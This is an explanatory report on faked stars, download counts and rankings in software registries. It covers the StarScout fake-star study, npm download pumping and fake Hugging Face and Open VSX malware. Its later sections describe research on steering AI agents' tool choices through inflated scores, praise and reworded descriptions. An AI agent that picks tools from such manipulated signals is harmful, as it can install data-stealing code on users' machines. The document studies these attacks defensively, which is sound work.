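Suppose a repository has 400 stars, including 80 gained in May, of which 60 look fake. The suspected stars make up 75% of May's stars and 15% of the total, so StarScout keeps the repository flagged. But if a project with 9,000 real stars bought 900 more, StarScout would drop it even if it detected all 900, because they would make up only 9% of the total.

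### What StarScout found

Before postprocessing, StarScout identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Postprocessing left 3.81 million suspected fake stars in 18,617 repositories, given by about 301,000 accounts. People often quote the 6.0 million stars together with the 18,617 repositories, but that star count is from before postprocessing.

The 3.81 million stars are just over 1% of all stars in the period, but they are concentrated in relatively few repositories. Campaigns surged in 2024 and peaked in July, when StarScout linked 16.7% of repositories with at least 50 new stars to a campaign. A developer comparing little-known projects that have a hundred stars each is therefore much more likely to encounter fake stars than the 1% suggests.

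Most of the repositories seem to have been meant to trick people into downloading malware. By January 2025, 90% of them had disappeared from GitHub, and 84% had been active for less than ten days. GH Archive doesn't keep files, so the researchers judged the deleted repositories mainly by their names, many of which advertised pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. They infer that most of these repositories contained malware, partly because surviving ones with similar names did.

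The researchers sorted 580 of the 1,783 surviving repositories into categories, including all the survivors that had reached GitHub's trending page or had links to a package registry. Spam and phishing made up 22.6% of the 580. AI projects, many of them start-up products or code for academic papers, were the largest category that wasn't plainly malicious, at 16.6%. In a random sample of the other survivors, tutorials and demonstrations (20.4%), which included lists of AI tools, were more common than AI projects (15.1%). Scaling up these figures gives somewhat under 300 surviving AI projects.

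Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns linked to a package that developers could install from a registry. Socket, a security company that employed one of the researchers, added StarScout's results to its alerts and found packages with suspected campaigns in 283 of two million customer inventories of software components. These figures don't show how common fake stars are among MCP tool servers, because the data end in December 2024, the month after Anthropic introduced MCP. The study estimates that bought stars attract few real ones, and only for about two months.

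### How far to trust the detector

To check how many fake stars StarScout misses, He and colleagues used a malware campaign that the security company Check Point had already documented. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). This is a good result for campaigns in which one network of accounts promotes hundreds of repositories. The test didn't measure how many stars StarScout misses when a start-up pays real people or trades stars with other projects. StarScout can also miss small purchases, slow deliveries and fake stars in projects that already have many real ones. Sellers of Facebook Likes have avoided similar detectors by imitating ordinary users.

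False accusations are harder to measure because outsiders can't easily prove that a star is fake. The researchers instead checked how many repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub. Of the repositories with suspected campaigns, 90% had disappeared, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. Of the repositories that StarScout initially flagged by the low-activity signature, only 14% had disappeared, compared with 79% of those that remained after postprocessing.

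This supports the results for malware, but it is much weaker evidence about the surviving repositories, the ones a developer might install. Suppose StarScout is right about 99% of the repositories it flags. About 186 of the 18,617 would then be wrongly flagged. Legitimate repositories rarely disappear, so nearly all of the 186 would be among the 1,783 survivors, and about one in ten surviving projects would have been flagged in error. He and colleagues recognised this risk and avoided naming projects unless they were obviously malicious.

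Real enthusiasm for agent frameworks can look like fraud. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler test that flagged any star with at least two of three warning signs: the account was at most seven days old, its profile was empty, or the repository received at least 50 stars in the same hour. The test flagged 27.7% of the stars for Langflow, 16.8% for AutoGPT and 5.9% for OpenAI's Agents SDK.

Over 60% of AutoGPT's stars arrived during busy hours, with up to 1,231 in a single hour. Any account with an empty profile that starred it during those hours had two warning signs, whether or not its owner had been paid. Langflow had few busy hours, and most of its flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. Merchants' accounts could produce this pattern, but so could newcomers who signed up to try Langflow, which lets people build agents with little code. Zhang and colleagues explicitly avoid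 calling the flagged stars fake. They treat rates under 5% as background noise, but they base this on He and colleagues' 5% figure for repositories that had disappeared, which measures something else.

*Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for eight kinds of abuse on GitHub and uses StarScout to detect fake stars. The tool scored above 89% on every measure, but the test set had only 392 examples, with a balanced mix of abusive and harmless ones. On GitHub as a whole, harmless projects far outnumber abusive ones, so a larger share of the tool's flags would be wrong.

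### What GitHub removes and what outsiders can check

GitHub acts against fake stars, but not always completely. He et al. reported 130 phishing repositories, all of which were gone by August 2025. But they also found malicious repositories that had lost their fake stars and were still online. One repository still had 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars after a year. It first looked like a machine-learning project, and its owner added a link to malware six months later. Anyone who judged it by its stars would have relied on a count unrelated to the new contents.

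Until 2026, a developer who doubted a repository's star count could open the list of people who had starred it and look for empty profiles. GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (June 2026) limited these lists to a repository's administrators and collaborators, because spammers were collecting users' details from them. As a result, outsiders can no longer inspect the accounts behind a star count.

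In September 2026, GitHub's *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* announced a partial replacement for outsiders, which gives star counts over time without names. Tianzhou's *The New GitHub Star History API* explains that the data include a count for each day since the repository was created. If a mail server that usually gets two stars a day gains 100 overnight, for example, a developer can see the jump and look for a product launch or news story that would explain it. The graph alone can't distinguish purchased stars from the effect of a popular post, and a seller who delivers stars slowly may leave no visible jump.

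Specialists may still be able to run something like StarScout, because as of July 2026 GitHub's documentation still showed account names in the public event feed that GH Archive records. But the feed includes only new stars, not withdrawn ones, according to OSS Insight's *FAQ*, so a count rebuilt from it can include stars that people have since taken back. Since January 2025, GitHub has kept these events for only 30 days instead of 90, according to its *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* (2024), so anyone investigating an older campaign has to rely on an archive.

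## Download counts and trending lists

Download counts are an imperfect measure of use, because programs fetch packages for many reasons besides using them and each registry has its own rule about which requests to count. They can look like a better measure than stars because starring a project takes only a click.

### What counts as a download

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has the simplest rule for counting downloads. According to its 2014 post *numeric precision matters*, it adds one to the count whenever it successfully sends out a package file. The recipient may be a developer, a build server (a machine that automatically assembles and tests software), a mirror (a copy of the registry run by someone else) or a robot that downloads every package for analysis.

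Download counts miss some use. A developer who reinstalls a package usually gets it from a copy saved on their own machine, which adds nothing to the count. Temporary build machines start without saved copies, so a company that runs 500 builds a day on them can add 500 downloads a day, while a developer who uses the same package daily for a year may add one.

npm left the robots in because filtering them is hard and never fully accurate, and because authors of testing and build tools care about automated use. It advised people to treat the counts as "directional indicators of package popularity" and not as numbers of users. The same caution applies to the half a billion monthly downloads that the Model Context Protocol project reported.

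PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, doesn't display download counts. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that the counts are highly inaccurate, that people try to inflate them, and that a high count doesn't mean a project is good. PyPI instead publishes a log of every download, including the time, the package version and the program that fetched it. Researchers can use the log to exclude known mirrors and other bots, as Shen and colleagues did. In the guide's example, the testing tool pytest had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, of which 24.3 million (93%) were made with pip, the standard Python installer.

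Mirrors distort the counts of little-known packages most. The mirroring program Bandersnatch accounted for only 0.23% of one day's 1.85 billion downloads, according to a participant in the Python forum thread *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*. But active mirrors fetch each new release whether or not anyone wants it, so they can make up most of the downloads of a package with few users. For popular packages, mirrors can make the counts too low. According to PyPI Stats, a website that publishes counts with and without known mirrors, installs from a mirror never appear in PyPI's log.

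Downloads by build servers are harder to remove. The two most common installers, pip and uv, record whether they are running on a build server, and the forum thread cites a one-day analysis in which build servers made up 27% of downloads. Their monthly share was between 10% and 30% for Wagtail, a system for managing websites, and between 20% and 50% for FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services. PyPI Stats includes these downloads in its totals. All such filters also depend on programs identifying themselves truthfully, so they are less reliable at removing downloads by programs that don't.

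According to its *Models Download Stats* page, Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, instead counts requests for certain files, usually a small configuration file, because one model may consist of many files. It also counts requests for information about such a file without fetching it, so a program can register a download without receiving the model. For datasets, the site merges everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes into a single download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*. The page on models describes no such merging.

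### Download pumping

In February 2026, an attacker used npm's counting rule to make a new package look popular. The package was called ambar-src, a name similar to ember-source, which had over 11 million downloads. The security company Tenable later named the technique download pumping.

Tenable's *Download pumping* describes how an attacker inflated the download count of a package called ambar-src. Mirrors, analysis robots and security scanners automatically download each new version of a package. The attacker published 428 harmless versions in two hours, and the package already had more than 30,000 downloads when the first malicious version appeared three days later. By the end there were 724 versions and about 50,000 downloads, or roughly 69 per version.

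Tenable tested this explanation by publishing many versions of three packages of its own. In the first, only the version number changed, and each version got about 136 downloads. The second included an installation script and got 142 per version. The third changed that script each time and got 158, which fits Tenable's expectation that security scanners examine a package more when its installation script changes. The scanners' downloads thus helped make a package look popular.

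At 136 downloads per version, ambar-src's 724 versions would have produced about 98,000 downloads, almost twice its actual count. Tenable doesn't explain the difference. Robots may fetch fewer versions when hundreds appear at once, or npm may have removed the package before some robots reached it. Automated traffic could account for the whole count, though this doesn't prove that nobody installed the package.

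The download count for the npm package ambar-src misled people at first, including Tenable. *New Malicious npm Package "ambar-src" Targets Developers with Open Source Malware* (Tenable, 2026) took 50,000 downloads as a sign of how quickly such threats spread. *Tenable warns of supply chain attack on npm Registry* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) then reported that people had downloaded the malicious package around 50,000 times in the five hours before npm removed it. But the first 30,000 downloads took place before the malicious code existed. At most about 20,000 came later, and bots made some or all of those too.

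The many versions also gave ambar-src a long release history, which made it look actively maintained. Developers interviewed by Larios Vargas and colleagues had named regular releases as a sign of a healthy library. The download count didn't have to be very high to stand out. *SpellBound* (2020) found that most packages on npm and PyPI had fewer than 350 downloads a week, including those by bots.

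An attacker can also inflate a count by automating downloads, without publishing anything new. According to Tenable, the developer Andy Richardson used this method in 2021 to give an unused npm package nearly a million downloads in a week. Tenable confirmed in 2026 that the method still worked, adding 17,000 downloads to a test package in about an hour with an ordinary office laptop. In *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, a study of free and open-source software, Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025) found no sign that npm limits how many downloads it counts from one address per day. They argue that a limit would make faking downloads much harder and place little burden on npm.

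Download counts therefore fail Spence's test even more clearly than stars do, because faking them costs almost nothing, whatever the quality of the package.

### How a trending list adds to the problem

Trending lists favour recent activity so that new projects have a chance to appear. This suits attackers, who need only a short burst of fake activity to get listed and may not have long before someone discovers the malware. The listing then brings real visitors, which makes faking activity more worthwhile.

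Outsiders can't easily tell how much fake activity it takes to reach a given place on a trending list. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, one user replied that the formula was probably not public. On 30 November 2026, InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* described nine new accounts that had posted fake installers for AI tools within two hours, and said that fakes of this kind were reaching GitHub's trending lists with bought stars. One of the accounts used the name of Langflow, the agent-building tool.

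### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The developer of the mail agent could use it as a safety tool to strip customers' details from messages before the agent reads them.

By early May, someone had published a fake copy of the model "openai/privacy-filter" on Hugging Face under the name "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found the malicious code on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed the repository. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) is the main account of the case.

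The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The instructions differed from the original only in telling users to download the repository and run a file to start the model. That file first ran decoy code that printed fake training results. It then fetched a command from a public web page and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could change what the malware did without changing the repository.

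On Windows, the command led to a program that stole passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and files, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised and replace every credential stored on it.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says someone almost certainly inflated these numbers. The evidence is strong for the likes, because 504 of the 667 accounts had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten had other kinds of names. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user who had uploaded six other repositories with nearly identical malicious code in April.

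HiddenLayer gave no similar breakdown of the downloads. They averaged almost four a second over the 18 hours, a rate that a simple program could produce. But some may have come from people who found the model at the top of the list, and the total doesn't separate those from automated downloads.

The number of people who lost data is unknown. HiddenLayer did not publish a victim count, and it can't be inferred from the number of downloads, because only people who ran the files on Windows were at risk. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* nevertheless said that the attackers had distributed the malware to more than 240,000 computers. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* was more careful, noting that the attackers had probably automated some of the downloads to push the repository up the ranking. The same doubt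 applies to the 1.7 million downloads of cloned agent skills.

### A case with a known victim

At least one large confirmed loss involved an inflated download count. Open VSX is a registry of extensions for code editors, including the AI editor Cursor. A blockchain developer searched it for an extension for Solidity, a programming language, and installed a fake one. Kaspersky, the security company that investigated, reported that the attackers stole about $500,000 in cryptocurrency. It said they had inflated the extension's download count to 54,000, which made it rank above the real one.

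According to Kaspersky's *How installing a fake extension from Open VSX led to cryptocurrency theft*, the fake extension ranked fourth in the search results and the real one eighth, even though the real one had 61,000 downloads. Something besides total downloads must have affected the order. The case shows that a fake can outrank the original and fool an experienced developer, but not how much the faked downloads contributed. An experiment on ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, tested the effect of a faked ranking more directly.

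After a different attack, the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, said in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that a reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of people affected, because bots and the attackers' own promotion had inflated the count. The foundation has an interest in a low estimate. Security companies benefit more from a high one, but Koi, which reported fake extensions with over 2.9 million downloads, also assumed that the attackers had faked most of those downloads.

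### Counting dependent projects

Instead of counting downloads, a developer can count a package's dependents, the projects whose code needs it to run. Each dependent reflects another author's choice to use the package. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) ranked PyPI packages by downloads and by PageRank, which gives a package more weight when important packages depend on it. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31, where 1 would mean identical order.

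But an author can inflate a package's count of dependents by publishing other packages that exist only to depend on it. This happened on a large scale after the tea project began offering cryptocurrency to open-source developers, based on a score that takes dependents into account. Swierzy and colleagues looked for the resulting spam on npm. One sign of a fake was that nearly all the packages it depended on, directly or indirectly, had appeared within four weeks of it. They found 71,710 fake packages, about 2% of all packages listed there. They checked 100 of these by hand and found no mistakes, so the true error rate is probably below 3%. At a 3% error rate, the chance of finding no mistakes in a sample of 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

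Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were fake. This is a clear example of Campbell's law, since the spam followed once the number of dependents was worth money. *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* (Burckhardt, 2025) describes a new wave in November 2025, also meant to inflate dependent counts, and AWS found groups of packages that depended on each other in circles.

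Indirect dependents were a more reliable signal. If three frameworks use a mail library and 10,000 packages use each framework, the library has three direct dependents but up to 30,000 indirect ones. When Swierzy and colleagues counted both kinds, none of the top 1,000 packages was fake. This is less reassuring for someone choosing among little-known tools, because a fake can look better than a rival with five dependents without reaching the top 1,000.

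A small number of fake dependents can also raise a package's score noticeably. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) studied SourceRank, which adds two points for every tenfold increase in dependents, so a package with 100 dependents gets four points for them. In the study's sample of packages uploaded to PyPI in late 2024, harmless packages scored 7.75 on average and malicious ones 3.46, so 100 fake dependents would nearly close the gap. Montaruli and colleagues still consider dependents among the hardest parts of the score to fake, because creating the extra packages takes some work.

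Swierzy and colleagues recommend starting from projects already known to be legitimate and counting how many of them rely on a package, directly or through other packages. Thousands of fake dependents then don't raise the package's score unless a trusted project uses one of them. An attacker would have to persuade a trusted project to adopt the package, or break into one. However, a legitimate new package also scores zero until a trusted project relies on it.

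Tool servers are finished programs that other packages rarely build on, so they are harder to judge by their number of dependent packages. The nearest equivalent would be the number of projects that list a server in their configuration files, which is the kind of record that *MCP-Eco* collects. Someone could create fake projects to inflate this number too.

### Counting organisations and length of use

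If registries counted distinct organisations, the company that runs 500 builds a day would count only once. They can't easily do this because people can download packages without identifying themselves, and participants in the Python forum thread thought requiring authentication would be very disruptive. Counting internet addresses is a rough substitute because a large company may use one address for all its staff and an attacker can use many.

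Even when a count is based on accounts, it is only as reliable as the registry's identity checks. Swierzy and colleagues rated measures that count each account once, such as stars, as the hardest to fake among those that can be measured automatically, yet stars are cheap to buy. A count of organisations would be similarly easy to fake if anyone could register an organisation with an email address. Tying the count to real-world identities would make it much harder to fake, though the researchers don't expect this to stop attackers completely.

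Swierzy and colleagues concluded that the history of a measure takes more effort to fake than its current value. Suppose a mail server has had 500 downloads a week for two years. Its total would be 52,000, about the same as ambar-src collected in a few days. A measure that counted months of regular use would give the mail server 24 and ambar-src one. Swierzy and colleagues also suggest looking for inconsistencies, such as the tea packages that had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week.

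A patient attacker can still publish a harmless package, keep its download count up and add malicious code later. Montaruli and colleagues note that SourceRank stops treating a package as new after six months, so an attacker only has to wait that long. Taking over an established package avoids the wait. Raj (2026) reported on 4 August that malicious versions had been published of a group of npm packages with about 515 million combined weekly downloads. That total counts some installations several times, but the packages were popular. Their long record of use was evidence that they worked, but it gave no protection against the new versions.

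### What registries have changed

Registries have done more to limit the damage from bad packages than to correct their download counts. The Eclipse Foundation announced security improvements in *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*, after years of relying mainly on investigating reported extensions. In 2026, Hugging Face users noticed that several models' all-time download counts were falling. A reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* suggested that the site might be correcting or filtering old numbers, but outsiders couldn't confirm this.

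npm has strengthened the login checks for package authors and added an option to its installer that refuses packages below a minimum age. Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before installing anything new, because security companies usually find malicious packages within a couple of days. The wait has to apply to each version as well as to the package. When the malicious version of ambar-src appeared, the package was already three days old, but npm removed it less than five hours later.

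## Whether faked popularity changes what people and agents install

Faking stars and downloads is cheap, but it works only if it leads someone to install the tool. The most careful experiments on this question found no detectable effect. But in a test on a skill marketplace, a skill with a faked download count ran thousands of times within a week. The two results come from very different settings, and the setting matters more as developers let agents choose tools for them.

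### Extra stars for new packages

Shen and colleagues ran two field experiments in 2023. The first used 622 packages that had just appeared on PyPI and had a public GitHub repository. They chose new packages because developers know least about their quality and so should rely most on popularity. Twenty GitHub users, including the researchers, starred 100 packages picked at random. The researchers also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of these packages from a vendor. After nine days, the median package had 69 stars in the group with bought stars, 20 among the other 75, and none in the control group.

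The researchers then tracked downloads until the end of October, excluding those by known bots. The median control package had 44 downloads by 20 June and 84 by 20 October. The table gives the difference from those figures, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | Extra stars | Extra downloads by 20 June | Extra downloads by 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars from acquaintances (75 packages) | 20 | 4 (−13 to 21) | 13 (−35 to 61) |
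| Bought stars as well (25 packages) | 69 | 5 (−42 to 52) | 10 (−50 to 70) |

All the intervals include zero, so the experiment gives no sign that the stars worked. But the intervals are wide enough that bought stars could have added as many as 52 downloads by 20 June, which would more than double the control group's 44. A tripling is unlikely. A later check found that the median star count in the group with bought stars had fallen from about 70 to 22, presumably because GitHub had removed them.

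Shen and colleagues compared medians because a few packages had enormous download counts. One of the 25 packages with bought stars was Google's firebase-functions, which had more than 525,000 downloads by the end of October. Google had announced the feature this package supports two days before the experiment began, so comparing averages would have wrongly attributed the resulting downloads to the stars. But a median also hides any effect limited to a few packages. An attacker may need only one company to install a malicious package, and the researchers acknowledge that it is nearly impossible to design an experiment that could detect so small an effect.

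### Extra downloads for a random sample of packages

In a second, much larger experiment, Shen and colleagues sampled 23,965 PyPI packages with at least five human downloads each and randomly chose 4,823 of them. In early June 2023, a script downloaded each chosen package 100 times, which raised the median count from about 20 to 100.

After the script stopped, the gap between the two groups stayed between 72 and 75 downloads for four months. It should have kept growing if a high count attracts more users. The 95% confidence interval for the gap's growth ran from −0.1 to 0.1 downloads a day. The fake downloads therefore brought the median package at most about 15 real ones over the 145 days that followed.

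The result is precise, but PyPI doesn't display download counts, so most people who installed one of these packages probably never saw the inflated count. The experiment is good evidence that fake downloads don't lead to more downloads by themselves, but weaker evidence about how developers act when they can see the count.

The result for the average package is far less precise because a handful of very popular packages dominate the average. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2,513 downloads a day to a gain of 4,211. Neither experiment detected an effect on activity in the GitHub repositories, such as new issues or proposed code changes.

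Shen and colleagues also found that human downloads predict later human downloads in ordinary PyPI data. Useful packages would produce this pattern even if nobody looked at the download counts, because they attract users month after month. The randomised experiments are therefore better evidence of whether high download counts attract more downloads.

### First place on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for skills used by OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer. *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a flaw that let anyone raise a skill's download count without limit. Silverfort reported the flaw to ClawHub's developers on 16 March 2026, and they fixed it within 24 hours.

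To test what an attacker could do with the flaw, Silverfort's researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. It also sent the user's name and the machine's network name to a server the researchers controlled. They requested more than 20,000 fake downloads, and within minutes the skill was first in its category. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies.

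The 3,900 figure counts executions, so the number of people affected could be much smaller. It averages 650 executions a day, which 65 users could produce if each user's assistant ran the skill ten times a day. Silverfort received a username with each execution but did not publish a count of distinct users.

The test also had no control group, such as an identical skill with an honest download count, so it doesn't show how much difference the fake downloads made. Many people want help with email and calendars, and some would probably have installed the skill anyway. Silverfort writes that users began finding it after the count went up, but gives no figures from before the increase. Silverfort also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells security products and uses the article to recommend its own plugin for screening skills.

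The test does show that an unknown author could get code onto strangers' machines through the top place in a marketplace category. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, had already done this in January 2026, when the marketplace was called ClawdHub. His skill, "What Would Elon Do", showed a harmless warning when someone used it, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot* reports that he raised its download count to over 4,000, putting it at the top of the chart, and that developers in seven countries downloaded it. His test also had no control group.

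### Whether fake stars attract real ones

He and colleagues, who built the StarScout detector, approached the question from another direction. They used repositories with suspected campaigns to estimate whether fake stars in one month go with more real stars in later months. Their model is a panel autoregression, which predicts a repository's new stars from its own past. With the estimated coefficients, the version that allows for lasting differences between repositories is

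log *r*ₜ = 0.364 log *r*ₜ₋₁ + 0.148 log *r*ₜ₋₂ + 0.097 log *R*ₜ₋₃ + 0.074 log *f*ₜ₋₁ + 0.029 log *f*ₜ₋₂ − 0.045 log *F*ₜ₋₃ + repository effect + month effect + error.

Here *r*ₜ is the number of real stars gained in month *t*, and *f*ₜ is the number of fake ones. *R*ₜ₋₃ and *F*ₜ₋₃ are the total real and fake stars the repository had by month *t* − 3. The repository effect accounts for anything constant about a project, such as its subject, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects all projects at once.

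Because the variables are logarithms, the coefficients describe proportional changes. Doubling the fake stars in one month is associated with 5% more real stars the next month (2^0.074 ≈ 1.05), compared with 29% more for doubling the real stars. For fake stars, the increase falls to 2% in the second month. After that, the association is negative, with about 3% fewer new real stars for each doubling of the older fake stars.

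The estimate comes from 12,738 monthly observations, not a randomized experiment. He and colleagues point out that an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that few people like, which could explain the later decline. The early increase could come from a product launch and its advertising, if start-ups buy stars in the same month. A star also counts as "real" whenever StarScout didn't flag it, so if a merchant delivers part of an order slowly enough to escape detection, those fake stars would count as real.

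The model predicts stars, which are a poor guide to installations, but its small early effect is consistent with the first experiment by Shen and colleagues, who found no sign that the stars they added attracted more stars. The later decline should worry a start-up that wants a lasting community, but it won't deter someone spreading malware, since most of the repositories that StarScout flagged were active for less than ten days.

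### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is the amount of popularity faked. Shen and colleagues kept the amount small on ethical grounds, because the packages' developers hadn't agreed to take part, and they warn that a real campaign might be larger and last longer. A package with 69 stars still looks obscure. Silverfort requested more than 20,000 downloads on a marketplace where the average skill had 579, according to a random sample of 3,000 in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026). But the faked downloads also moved Silverfort's skill up the search results, so the test can't separate the effect of the download count from that of the higher ranking.

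Position probably matters more. A star count on a project's page can influence only people who have already reached that page, while a higher rank brings in people who would otherwise never have seen it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people a month visit a package's page and two of them install it. If extra stars doubled the share who install, the package would gain two installations a month, or ten over five months, which would fit inside every interval in the table above. If a first-place ranking instead raised visits to 2,000 a month and the share who install stayed at one in ten, the gain would be 198 installations a month.

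Shen and colleagues added too few stars to put a repository on GitHub's trending page, so any effect would have had to come mainly from people seeing that others had starred it. Their experiments therefore don't contradict Silverfort's test, since a number may have little effect when it is only displayed but a large effect when a marketplace sorts by it.

The dose needed to change a ranking may also be modest. Saha and colleagues tested a ranking score modelled on ClawHub's:

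score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

If the logarithm is natural, 100 downloads add 0.37 to a skill's score and 20,000 add 0.79. Having 200 times as many downloads only about doubles the bonus, so the first hundred fake downloads raise the score far more than any later hundred. In one test, the researchers reworded newly listed skills to match likely searches better and gave the reworded copies no downloads. The copies outscored the originals in 94% of cases at launch, but in only 40% an hour later, when the originals had had time to collect downloads.

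A third possible explanation is that people who choose packages are more careful than the people or agents who choose skills. Shen and colleagues argue that developers have good reason to look beyond a star count, because a bad package breaks their own software. They cite an experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor in which fake upvotes on a news site led to higher ratings later, except on posts about information technology. But people who have reason to be careful can still choose badly. Most participants in Song and colleagues' mock marketplace knew something about MCP, and they avoided malicious servers about as often as they would have by choosing at random.

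Silverfort doesn't report how many installations came from people and how many from agents acting for them, so its test can't settle whether faked popularity changes what each group installs. A marketplace could find out by listing harmless skills and varying the displayed count and search position separately. Shen and colleagues suggest a similar test using pairs of identical packages with different names.

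### When an agent makes the choice

Silverfort's researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent searched ClawHub and chose their skill, explaining that it had the highest score. That score depended partly on downloads. A faked download count can therefore influence an agent's choice even if the agent never considers popularity, because the score looks like a measure of how well the skill fits the request.

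This was a single demonstration with a skill made for the task. Larger experiments have tested how models choose between tools, but they mostly varied what authors write about their own tools. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models pairs of tools that worked identically and edited the description of one. Each pair appeared in both orders, so that a preference for the first tool listed would cancel out. The researchers then compared how often a model used each tool correctly:

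| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A claimed number of GitHub stars | 1.1 to 1.2 times | no clear change |
| A claimed number of users | 1.3 times | no clear change |
| A claim of active maintenance | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| An assertive claim to be the best choice | 7.5 times | 7.8 times |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 times | 11.2 times |

The claims about popularity had the weakest effects, and larger numbers didn't help. GPT-4.1 responded about as much to a claim of 1,000 stars as to one of 100,000. The effect varied by model, though, and OpenAI's o4-mini used the version with a claimed number of users about twice as often as the original. The models couldn't check any of these claims, and the experiment didn't test a count displayed by a registry, which a model might reasonably trust more.

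In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested the effect of praise separately from that of useful information. He fixed his hypotheses in advance and asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, to choose between two tools. Calling a tool popular among developers raised its share of choices by 18 percentage points for nano and 16 for mini. Combining four kinds of praise raised it by 44 and 43 points. On applications held back for a final test, the combined praise still added more than 30 points, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect. For both models, a verifiable specification did about as well as a single superlative.

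Praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. In one task, the agent had to email 120 people, and one of the two tools could send to only three. Nano never chose that tool without praise, but chose it in 20% of trials when praise was added. Across four tasks with numerical limits like this, praise raised the rate at which nano chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. Neither model chose a tool that lacked the required language or region, no matter how much praise it had.

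### Why authors will keep praising their tools

Wang also worked out why authors have a reason to add praise even if it helps nobody. Suppose two equivalent tools each get half of an agent's calls, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by *κ*. If only one author uses praise, that tool's share becomes

*κ*/(1 + *κ*).

For nano, *κ* was about 23, so adding praise raises an author's share from 50% to 96%. The rival's share falls to 4%, but adding the same praise brings it back to 50%. Each author therefore gains 46 percentage points by adding praise, whatever the other does. If both add it, each has 50% again and the praise gives the agent no information. A bad author can add praise as easily as a good one, so praise fails Spence's test for an informative signal.

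Rewording a skill's description, even without adding boasts, can also have a large effect on whether agents choose it. Saha and colleagues paired real ClawHub skills with copies that did the same thing but had reworded descriptions. Agents running on four models chose the copy in 77.6% of trials on average.

### Position and fit

When two tools' descriptions don't distinguish them, models rely heavily on list order. In Wang's experiment, identical tools got a share about 72 percentage points higher in first place than in second. The direction varies by model, and in an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. A faked count that moves a tool up a list could therefore influence an agent that never sees the count or a score, but whether this helps the tool would depend on the model.

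Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured these preferences in seven models, using ten groups of five tools that could all do the same task. For each group, they calculated how far the model's choices were from an even split:

*δ* = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/5|,

where *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool *i*. If one tool gets 60% of the choices and the other four get 10% each, *δ* is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the choices would have to move to make the split even. The researchers made the same calculation for positions in the list and averaged the two results. The averages ran from 0.25 to 0.38. Larger models were less biased than smaller ones, and the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the tool's description matched the request.

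Choosing the closest match can favour a tool that merely uses the right words. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared skills by how well agents performed with them. Skills that ranked high for relevance sometimes matched the topic but left important steps for the agent to work out. Ranking the same candidates by the steps they supported raised the success rate of the first choice by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points.

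These experiments used models that were small or have since been replaced, so the exact effects may not hold for the strongest agents of late 2026. They still suggest some changes for registries. When Wang put each tool's limits in separate fields and removed the sales text, nano chose the adequate tool in 88% of the trials with numerical limits, compared with 49% when praise and limits appeared together in prose. A warning in the standing instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one of five models. Separate fields help only if their contents are true, and Wang didn't test how a registry would verify them.

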